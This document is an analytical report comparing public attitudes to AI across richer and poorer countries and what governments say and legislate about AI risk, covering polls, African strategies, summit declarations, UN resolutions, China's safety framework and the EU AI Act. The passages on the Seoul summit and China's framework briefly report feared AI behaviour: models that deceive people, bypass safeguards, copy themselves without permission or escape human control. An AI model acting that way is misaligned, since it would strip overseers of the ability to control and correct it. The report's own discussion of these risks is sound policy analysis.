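Nine of the 25 countries in Pew's data are middle-income by the World Bank's definition. The median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 31% in these countries, against 36% in the sixteen high-income countries. The median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. People in the middle-income countries were much more likely to give no answer, with a median of 9% against 2%.

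Several countries break the pattern. Brazil was almost as worried as the United States, while South Korea and Israel, both rich, were among the least worried. India's figure is low partly because a quarter of respondents did not answer. Among those who did, 26% were mainly concerned, well above South Korea's 16%.

Pew repeated the survey in 37 countries in 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) again found concern especially widespread in high-income countries and reported that it was growing in some places. The Russian news site АПН relayed some of the country figures in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026). Australia had the largest share of people who were mainly concerned, at 53%, followed by the United States and Brazil at 52%. Brazil was slightly more worried than in 2025 and remained a clear exception among the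 emerging economies.

### One set of countries, two rankings

Pew's 2026 survey also asked whether AI would lead to more jobs or fewer. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) notes that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones. But the order of the rich countries on this question is quite different from their order on the question about daily life.

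| Country | Mainly concerned about AI in daily life, 2025 | Expect AI to cut more jobs than it adds, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% (1st) | 71% (3rd) |
| Australia | 49% (2nd) | 76% (joint 1st) |
| Greece | 47% (3rd) | 68% (4th) |
| Canada | 45% (4th) | 61% (joint 5th) |
| Britain | 39% (5th) | 61% (joint 5th) |
| France | 35% (6th) | 60% (7th) |
| South Korea | 16% (7th) | 76% (joint 1st) |

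South Korea moves from last place on one question to joint first on the other, probably because the two questions measure different things. Someone can be sure that AI will destroy jobs and still find it as exciting as it is worrying, and 61% of South Koreans chose that middle answer in 2025. The different survey years don't explain the change, because in 2026 South Korea still had more people who were mainly excited (21%) than mainly concerned. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, at 54%. Pew's work could therefore be used to support calling South Korea either relaxed about AI or alarmed by it.

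The middle answer affects totals as well as rankings. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of Americans took it and only 9% were mainly excited. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good, nearly four times Pew's share of positive answers. Still, more Americans were negative than positive in all five surveys.

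Changing the question can reverse the balance of opinion across countries. Gallup published a 37-country poll five days after Pew's. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. In Pew's survey, people in most countries were more concerned than excited, and АПН lists only five where the excited outnumbered the concerned: Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh. Gallup also found that in 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected it to be good for their country in only 18. People may reasonably think that a chatbot will help them while AI as a whole makes society worse.

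*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports high levels of worry in Western countries, much as Pew found. It is therefore fairly certain that people in rich Western countries are more anxious about AI than most, but much less certain how hopeful people in poorer countries are in absolute terms.

### Whom the pollsters reach

Online polls in poorer countries miss most of the people who are poor, rural or rarely online. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in the autumn of 2025, including about 1,000 each in India and Nigeria. It recruited them from online panels and by "river sampling" (inviting people while they browse other websites). Such respondents tend to be more urban and better educated than the rest of the population.

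People who answer workplace surveys can differ greatly from the average citizen. Stanford HAI puts the use of AI at work above 80% in India and Nigeria. In Pew's survey, conducted face to face in both countries, only 46% of Indian adults had heard or read even a little about AI. The two figures are compatible because surveys of workplace use leave out people without jobs and probably most farmers and street traders, so the 80% figure does not describe India's population as a whole.

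The bias probably makes poorer countries look more enthusiastic than they are. In about half of the countries in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. People who spent less time online were also more likely to be mainly concerned in many countries. In Greece, 52% of people who were online less often were mainly concerned, compared with 20% of those online almost constantly. A survey of only the almost constant users would have put concern in Greece at 20% instead of 47%. This pattern may not hold in India or Kenya, where many people who are rarely online have no opinion of AI.

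Controlling for education, as the Melbourne and KPMG study does, only partly solves the problem. It lets researchers compare educated Nigerians with educated Canadians, but it can't show what Nigerians whom the survey never reached think. People who join opt-in panels may also differ from others of the same age and schooling, or answer carelessly. Roser excluded such polls from his comparison. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked a randomly recruited sample.

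Pew's interview methods also complicate the comparison. In its 2025 survey, Pew interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries, but in only one high-income country, Israel. In the others it used the telephone or a randomly recruited panel. People can answer differently in person than by phone, so some of the five-point gap between richer and poorer countries may come from the type of interview. Israel's results give some reason to suspect this. There, 16% of people gave no answer, compared with about 6% in the next-highest high-income country, even though Israelis had heard a fair amount about AI.

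### How much depends on the country

Comparing countries can also obscure disagreement within them. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed data from the 2024 International Social Survey Programme, a collaboration of national research institutes, which covered attitudes to specific uses of AI in 29 countries. Roughly six in ten adults worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car and about half were uncomfortable with a robot performing an operation. Differences between countries accounted for only 5 to 7% of the variation in these attitudes, and the rest was among people in the same country.

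That figure makes countries sound more alike than they are. If 60% of people in one half of the world worried about something and 40% in the other half did, the gap would be large for an opinion poll. But it would account for only 4% of the variation in individual yes-or-no answers, because both halves would contain many people on each side. A share of 6% would mean that countries typically sit about 12 points above or below the average. National averages therefore differ enough for politicians to notice, even though nationality is a poor guide to what any one person thinks.

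The Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions. Like Brazil, it is a middle-income country that does not fit the pattern of hopeful emerging economies. Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than most with driverless cars and robotic surgery. These results suggest national experience with a technology may matter as much as income, though the survey was not designed to test this.

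### Worry about AI is not fear of catastrophe

None of these questions measures how likely people think a catastrophe is. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people worldwide who say AI products make them nervous has risen to 52%. A translator who fears losing clients or a parent who worries about fake videos could agree with that statement without ever having thought about a pandemic or a machine out of human control.

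In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". According to Roser, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. He concludes that 73% of Americans believe there is such a risk. This is plausible, but the poll didn't measure how large they think the risk is. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might well be "somewhat concerned" about the end of humanity, and the question itself introduces the idea that AI could cause it.

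Neither Pew's 2025 survey nor the three questions that Bautista and colleagues analysed covered anything so extreme, so they cannot show whether Kenyans or Indonesians share the American worry. The polling firm Public First came closer in June 2026 with a survey of 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that loss of human control over advanced AI was one of the most common fears, alongside job displacement and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The survey also pointed to a growing gap between countries, with worry about white-collar and entry-level jobs especially acute in advanced economies. The poll is at best a hint about India or Nigeria, because a fear that is common overall may not be common in every country.

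Policy Magazine reports that 51% of people surveyed by Ipsos had confidence in narrow AI, such as translation tools and spam filters, and that confidence fell when the question mentioned "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". People evidently distinguish between the AI they use and the AI that some experts warn about. High trust in AI in Nigeria or Egypt may therefore be trust in tools like translation apps, and people there could still be considerably uneasy about more powerful systems.

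These polls of the public are also weak evidence of what governments think. Stanford HAI finds wide gaps between AI experts and the public on employment, the economy and healthcare, so there is little reason to assume that officials share the average citizen's view. Officials are mostly educated and spend much of their working day online, so an online panel may reflect their views better than those of the country they govern. Interviews with ministers and regulators would be better evidence, particularly if the interviewers promised anonymity and asked separately how likely a catastrophe was and whether the official's own country could do anything about it.

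### What the answers imply for stakes, beliefs and trust

People's reasons for trusting or distrusting AI give the stakes explanation some support. Policy Magazine attributes high trust in emerging economies to hopes of better access to healthcare, public services and finance, and low trust in industrial economies to fears of job loss, bias and disinformation. Expectations about jobs also fit, since a country with few office workers has fewer office jobs to lose. In Pew's 2026 survey, Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs than to cut them, and only by 27% to 26%.

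But in Pew's 2025 data, people in poorer countries were not more excited about AI than people in richer ones, which suggests they did not expect much larger gains. In every country in the 2026 survey, more people thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than thought it would narrow it. Pakistan had the largest share expecting a narrower gap, at 24%. These expectations matter for the luxury-good argument because it assumes that the average citizen receives the average gain.

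Beliefs about AI also differ with a country's income, chiefly because many people in poorer countries know little about it. Pew found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per head and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI. People who have never heard of AI cannot think it likely to cause a catastrophe, and may give no answer. Learning more would not necessarily alarm people in these countries. Within many countries, those who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be excited about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. But better-informed people also tend to be younger and more often online, so knowledge may not be what makes them enthusiastic. Public polls also can't show whether governments underrate the speed of AI progress, because they don't measure what officials believe.

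The surveys offer less evidence on the trust explanation, and it is mixed. In 2025 Pew asked people in the 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. In India 89% trusted their own government, compared with 22% in Greece. Publics abroad are thus wary of the two countries that build almost all frontier models. This need not make them dismiss warnings, because a person who doubts that the US government will control American labs has more reason to fear an accident. The Melbourne and KPMG study also found more confidence in industry in emerging economies than in advanced ones, which is evidence against widespread suspicion of the companies there.

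To separate stakes from beliefs, a survey would have to ask people how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and, separately, how high a chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for, say, doubling their income. If Indians and Americans thought catastrophe equally likely but Indians would accept a higher risk, that would favour the stakes explanation. If Indians simply thought catastrophe less likely, that would favour the belief explanation. The large surveys tend to merge the two questions. The answer "more concerned than excited", for example, combines the chance of harm, its severity and the expected benefit, so a country can score low on it for either reason.

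## What governments say in strategies, speeches and declarations

Official texts are better evidence of governments' views than polls of the public, but governments write them for an audience. A national AI strategy is partly meant to attract investors, and a summit declaration has to be acceptable to everyone who signs it. Both are better evidence of what governments want to be known for than of what ministers believe about catastrophic risk.

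### How African governments write and talk about AI

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten African states and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the AU. They scored each strategy on four points:

- tone, which could be enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental" (AI as a development tool that needs managing);
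- emphasis on development;
- safety, meaning the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management;
- depth, meaning how specific the strategy is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

All thirteen national strategies scored high on development. Safety scores varied much more, both between countries and between a government's strategy and its leaders' public statements.

| Safety score | National strategies | Speeches and statements |
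|---|---|---|
| High | Nigeria, Morocco | Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

A government can score high on safety without worrying about catastrophe. Nigeria's strategy categorizes risks and has a formal method for assessing them. But almost all the safety concerns that Iluobe and Selvan found were about near-term harms such as disinformation, loss of privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs. They found very little on what they call structural risks, which include the concentration of AI power in a few hands, the erosion of democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Their remark that such risks seemingly get "no attention at all" is slightly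 overstated, because Kenya's strategy names the power of big platforms as a problem. Their structural category also differs from catastrophic risk. It includes dependence on foreign technology, and they do not list help with biological weapons as either a structural risk or a near-term harm.

Of the nine countries in both columns of the table, four score lower on safety in their speeches than in their strategies, four score the same, and only South Africa scores higher. Ethiopia has the widest gap, with a medium to high score for its strategy and a low one for its speeches. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026 that "our slumber" worried him more than AI did. Speeches may score lower because the officials who draft strategies borrow from international models, which usually have a chapter on ethics, while a prime minister at a technology event wants to sound ambitious. If so, the speeches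 may be the better guide to governments' priorities.

The scores are rough. The eleven bodies average about three statements each, thirty-five in total, so one cautious speech could change a country's score. Iluobe and Selvan used only statements in which AI was the main subject, and left some out because of language and translation problems. They scored the documents by hand and describe no check on whether other readers would score them the same way. They also point out that strategies often promise more than a government can carry out, and that most African states have no AI strategy. Their sample therefore covers the part of the continent that has paid the most attention to AI.

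### Whether safety is a luxury for these governments

Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in the view that AI safety is a luxury good, which governments short of clinics, schools and electricity can reasonably leave for later, but they give two replies. First, they argue that the most important AI risks for African countries are already present: disinformation, misuse of surveillance, job losses and growing dependence on foreign technology. Second, they argue that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is not fixed. Optimistic talk about AI plays down the constraints, and large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent.

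The first reply counts against the idea that African governments can put off dealing with all AI risks, but it doesn't affect the economic argument about catastrophe, because in Jones's model it doesn't matter whether the danger is near or far. The second reply is plausible, since companies that sell AI benefit from optimism about it, but Iluobe and Selvan give no example of a company shaping a particular African strategy.

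Their scores allow a crude test of the luxury argument. The richer countries in the sample do not score higher on safety, though they should if the argument explains the differences within Africa. Ethiopia and Rwanda are among the poorest and score medium to high, while Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire are richer and score low. Thirteen countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and incomes vary much less within Africa than between Africa and the United States. Still, the only support these strategies offer for the stakes explanation is that they all emphasize development, which a government might do whatever it thought about risk.

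Iluobe and Selvan also offer a more practical reason, which fits the influence explanation better. Near-term harms have identifiable victims and fall under existing laws and regulators. No African parliament can govern the structural risks alone, and even a government that recognises them may struggle to turn concern into policy. A national strategy is mostly a list of things that ministries can do, so leaving catastrophe out of one is weak evidence that officials think it unlikely.

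### Four summits

International declarations are a better place to look for such concern, because a government with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing by signing a warning. Since 2023 governments have held four large AI summits: Britain's AI Safety Summit (2023) at Bletchley Park, the AI Seoul Summit (2024), the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris and the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and a larger group of ministers agreed the more detailed *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The table uses the ministers' text.

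| Summit | Who joined | Gravest harm in the text | Access in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | Equitable sharing of benefits, training, joint research |
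| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the AU Commission, including China but not the US or Britain | Risks to "information integrity" | First of six priorities |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, China, Britain and Russia | None | Most of the declaration |

At Bletchley, governments said that catastrophic harm could be deliberate or unintentional, and that they were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Ministers in Seoul were more specific, describing models that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and models that might escape oversight by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards or copying themselves without permission. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, in time for the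 Paris summit.

The Paris statement contains no such thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. In one of its seven thematic sections, on "secure and trusted AI", the governments recognise the importance of security, voluntary industry measures and suitable policy frameworks. The other sections cover affordable computing, economic growth, scientific research, public services, skills and energy efficiency.

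Participants at the New Delhi summit still discussed safety. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes panels on testing and a presentation by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the latest International AI Safety Report, which covers thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The governments left these subjects out of the text they jointly endorsed.

### Why the warnings disappeared

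A change in who signed cannot explain much of this. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye had also endorsed the New Delhi declaration by 24 February 2026, when IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported the total in its title. Nineteen countries joined all four texts, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and New Zealand, which joined the Bletchley declaration late, in October 2024. A larger group could still have weakened the language, because each new government must accept every sentence, but China, India, Brazil and several African countries had already accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

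The American position is a more likely reason that the Paris statement left out catastrophic harm. The Biden administration joined the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Three weeks after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", according to CyberScoop (2025). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Associated Press (2025). France and its partners may have softened the statement in the hope of an American signature, though the published text doesn't show whether they did. The United States refused to sign, as did Britain, whose government said it would only join initiatives in the national interest, according to Reuters.

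American influence is easier to see in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who led the US delegation, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Brookings thinks this may show that the United States is somewhat open to non-binding cooperation.

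The hosts probably mattered at least as much. Each chose its summit's name and shaped its agenda. Britain focused on safety, South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, and France and India named their summits for "action" and "impact". India presented itself as the first host from the Global South and as a bridge to countries that fear economic barriers or rules will shut them out of AI. The declaration's themes closely match that aim.

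The Seoul summit helps to separate these influences. The US administration was the same as at Bletchley, but the host was new and access had its own section. Even so, ministers described the dangers more specifically than at any of the other three summits. More attention to access therefore need not displace warnings. The warnings did not disappear until Paris, after both the host and the US administration had changed, so the texts alone are not enough to tell which change mattered more. The two probably reinforced each other.

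Twenty-six governments endorsed both the Bletchley declaration, which includes a warning of catastrophe, and the later New Delhi declaration, which does not. They may not have changed their minds in between, since neither text obliged them to do anything. For the same reason, their signatures are poor evidence of what they believe. The signatures do at least show that some governments in trailing countries have considered catastrophic risk and have been willing to sign a warning about it.

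Kratsios also made the stakes argument on behalf of developing countries. He said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects incumbents and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He then offered those countries financing, volunteer engineers and a programme for exporting American chips, models and cloud services. Reassurance from a government that wants to sell AI deserves the same suspicion as warnings that serve the companies or states issuing them, so a minister who distrusts only the warnings must have some other reason for ignoring them.

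### Two resolutions at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI. The United States led *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), and China led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024). *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) compares the support each resolution received.

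| | American-led, 21 March 2024 | Chinese-led, 1 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | 123, including China | More than 140, with American support |
| First commitment | To bridge AI and other digital divides | To bridge AI and other digital divides, and cooperate on building capacity |
| Risks | A list that includes discrimination, false information, accidents and malicious actors | "Potential risks and challenges", with a later reference to racism and bias |
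| Safeguards | Testing before deployment, monitoring, incident reports, data protection | A general call for safe and trustworthy systems |
| Access | Finance, training, technology transfer on agreed terms | The same, plus a "non-discriminatory business environment" |

The two resolutions are more alike than the rivalry between their sponsors would suggest. The first commitment in the American resolution on safe AI is about access, and its title puts opportunities first. China was not among the 55 countries that first sponsored the draft, but it had become a sponsor by the time the resolution was adopted. Governments adopted both resolutions by consensus, so no government had to choose between safety and access.

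Both resolutions use almost the same opening words about the improper or malicious use of AI. The American resolution says such use "could hinder" development and then lists harms, while the Chinese one says it "could pose potential risks" and the sentence ends soon afterwards. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* reports that the American representative who introduced the first resolution spoke of AI's many "existential challenges". She then talked about elections, and the resolution's list of harms goes no further than accidents and threats from malicious actors.

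In calling for a non-discriminatory business environment, China was asking for access for itself as well as for poorer countries. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that China had put forward the resolution because of the widening gap between the developed North and the developing South. At the same press conference he attacked a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said that such actions did not create an inclusive business environment. The two requests are very different, because poorer countries need money, training and connections, while China needs other governments to lift restrictions on advanced technology and capital.

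### India's preference for innovation

India's official position appears to put access before caution. The IT ministry's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (MeitY, 2025) set out seven principles, or "sutras", one of which is "Innovation over Restraint". The government's Press Information Bureau (2026) later summed up the guidelines with the same idea and linked AI to India's aim of becoming a developed country by 2047. The ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines with Deliberate Focus on Enabling Innovation* (2025).

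The slogan is less sweeping in context. According to a second note by the law firm AZB & Partners (2025), the ministry adapted the seven principles from a framework by India's central bank. The central bank probably had lenders in mind rather than the makers of frontier models. The full wording puts "responsible innovation" ahead of cautionary restraint, and another principle covers safety, resilience and sustainability. The guidelines also give India's AI Safety Institute a technical role. In his message introducing them, Krishnan wrote about preventing algorithmic bias and protecting vulnerable groups.

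India had also joined the warnings at Bletchley and Seoul, which are compatible with its guidelines. A government can believe that a frontier model might help someone make a weapon and still see no reason to restrain an Indian start-up that builds a farming app in Marathi. The restraint India rejects is mostly on its own firms, which do not build the most dangerous models. This fits the influence explanation, but it fits the belief explanation equally well if officials also think the danger is remote. The guidelines are about domestic policy and do not show which explanation is correct.

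### China's warnings about loss of control

China is the clearest case of a trailing country that both warns of catastrophe and presses for access. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, guidance from an official standards committee, TC260. The first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), included nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks, since AI might help malicious actors learn how to make them. It also mentioned, as an extreme scenario, an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

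The committee released a second edition on 15 September 2025. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) reports that it added grades for different levels of risk and a way to update countermeasures as the technology changes. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the new edition showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The state newspaper China Daily reported the framework's warning that future systems might become self-aware and try to escape human control. Sheehan and Singer treat the framework as a record of what China's technical experts and policy advisers think. That makes it better evidence of belief than a summit text, though China's leaders may not share every concern in it.

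China demands access just as plainly. The first edition of the framework includes a principle of international cooperation and "shared benefits". Fu Cong told reporters in July 2024 that the world must act to reduce the "dangers and the risks" of AI development, and in the same session demanded that the United States drop its investment restrictions. China has since proposed a new international body for cooperation on AI.

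China's position weakens the belief explanation as a general account. Its government describes loss of control in an official framework and still presses hard for chips and capital, so demanding access does not prove that officials think catastrophe unlikely. China's position also complicates the trust explanation. A sceptic in Jakarta or Nairobi may suspect that American labs talk about runaway AI to impress investors or keep out competitors. But a Chinese standards committee lists some of the same dangers, and it gains nothing from helping those labs. The committee could have its own motives, since a long list of risks also helps justify state control over companies and what they publish. Still, the American and Chinese motives differ enough that the overlap between their warnings should count as some evidence that the dangers are real.

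Naming a risk is still much easier than acting on it. A government seriously worried about the abuse of open-source models would eventually have to consider limits on publishing weights, even though publishing them has won Chinese companies users around the world. The requirements that regulators place on Chinese labs are therefore a better measure of the concern than the framework.

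## What governments have put into law and safety institutions

Passing a law is a bigger commitment for a government than signing a summit declaration, because a law must be followed and enforced. Governments without a frontier developer have written a great deal about general-purpose AI, but most of it is advice, and very little of it applies to the companies that build the models.

### How much of the law is binding

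Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of their twenty jurisdictions up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 documents that deal with general-purpose AI. They counted provisions, usually one per section, because the same law can contain both strict duties and vague recommendations. If a full search found nothing in an area and an outside expert had nothing to add, they recorded a "confirmed absence". This distinguishes countries that have no rule from countries that nobody has checked, though a better search could still overturn the finding.

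They looked for provisions in four areas.

| Area | What counts | Jurisdictions with any provision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A duty to assess risks that could seriously harm people or disrupt a whole sector | 16 | Under a quarter of provisions require anyone to send the result to a named authority |
| Evaluation | A duty to test a model or check claims about it | 16 | 6 of 136 provisions are binding |
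| Prohibitions and monitoring | A ban, or a duty to watch for serious incidents | 18 | 56% of the 127 bans do not mention how anyone would notice a breach |
| Incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm | 12, two of them only through EU law | 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a consequence |

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas (fifteen, according to another passage in the same paper). Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22%) are binding. The EU has 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

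Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. But their detailed results also list an article of South Korea's 2025 AI law among the binding provisions that reach developers. At most, two of the twenty jurisdictions require evaluation, and even the EU lets developers do the testing themselves.

Companies can face more pressure than the law formally imposes. Japan has 25 provisions and no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk losing its licence. But this pressure works best on firms the state already supervises or buys from. It would have little effect on a Californian lab with no local licence to lose, unless the lab wanted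 a government contract.

The risks that could cause the most harm have the fewest provisions. On risk assessment, 21 provisions mention fundamental rights, while 11 mention help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 11 mention loss of control. Of those that apply specifically before a model's release, all the provisions on loss of control and all but one on weapons are in EU documents. The exception is in a voluntary testing framework in Singapore. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition concerning such weapons across all twenty jurisdictions and none on offensive cyber capabilities, but they left out defence and national security law, where some governments would put such rules.

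### Strict bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile

Some of the most demanding texts in the sample are bills from countries with small AI industries. Three of the four countries below are in the lower half of Schwab and colleagues' ranking of middle powers by economic weight, computing power, diplomacy and similar measures.

| Country | Date of bill | Some of what it would do | Status in mid-2026 |
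|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2023 | Require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents | In committee after more than three years |
| Chile | 2024 | Impose four evaluation duties on developers and on organisations that use AI | Stalled; two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form |
| Nigeria | 2025 | Require risk assessments; have a regulator accredit AI auditors | In committee |
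| Kenya | 2026 | Require risk assessments before release; create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers | In committee |

These bills are evidence against the idea that poorer countries ignore the risks of AI. Kenya and Nigeria are the best test, since Chile is a high-income country and Brazil an upper-middle-income one. Kenya is drafting stricter duties than Japan or Singapore, which rely on guidance and voluntary tools. That would be surprising if safety were a concern only for rich countries. Schwab and colleagues ask whether countries regulate less ambitiously as their AI industries grow, but they rightly leave the question open, because twenty hand-picked jurisdictions are not enough to answer it.

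Introducing a bill is still an easy way to show concern, because the four governments have not yet had to enforce anything or face a developer that threatens to withdraw. One of the Chilean experts described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, so its strictness may reflect the EU's priorities more than Chile's. Universities, companies and civil society groups all opposed the text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and is the only one of the twenty jurisdictions with no provisions at all.

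The bills are also weak evidence that lawmakers are concerned about catastrophe. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in them that requires developers to assess weapons or loss-of-control risks specifically before release. Outside the EU, most duties to assess risk concern fundamental rights and general harm to society, in language that lawmakers took from data protection law. The African strategies also concentrate on near-term harms.

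Another survey of governments, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, rates 24 countries on 22 indicators of how ready they are to handle frontier risks. High-income countries are clearly better prepared, while upper-middle-income countries and the poorest group score about the same as each other. These results give only weak support to the luxury argument, because the poorest group contains only three countries and many of the indicators measure things that cost money, such as teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses. The scores don't distinguish governments that can't afford such a team from those that don't want one.

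### The European Union's duties for model developers

The EU is the trailing region that has done the most to regulate frontier developers directly. Its AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of models with systemic risk must:

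- assess the systemic risks;
- test the model adversarially, meaning that testers try to make it misbehave;
- report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay".

South Korea's threshold is ten times higher than the European one, and its duties apply only to models that are also state of the art and pose severe risks. GPT-5 would be above the European threshold and below the Korean one, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate.

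A code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, fills in the details of the European duties. It covers large accidents, loss of control and help with weapons. It is also one of only two documents in Schwab and colleagues' sample that provide for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

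Researchers disagree about how much power this gives the EU over American labs. Schwab and colleagues describe Christoph's argument that AI rules do not spread abroad as European privacy rules did, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra paperwork only to its European customers. Iradukunda argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much and signatories would follow the code worldwide. Both could be right about different duties, since it is easy to limit a documentation rule to Europe but hard to limit a rule that changes how a developer trains its model.

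### What the EU delayed, and why

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The biggest change was to the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and border control, a delay of 16 months;
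- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys, a delay of 12 months;
- 2 December 2026 for watermarks on AI-generated content.

The amendment did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that it rolled back nothing already in force. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The one clear softening for frontier models was a technical change. The Commission lost its power to give a code of practice general validity, so it can no longer extend the code's detailed safety rules to companies that refuse to sign.

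Competitiveness was a large part of the official case for delay. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) quotes the talk of "burden reduction" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness" that surrounded the amendment. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, buying time without solving that problem. The delay also had a practical reason. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* reports that industry had complained about compliance costs and the late publication of the technical standards companies needed to comply.

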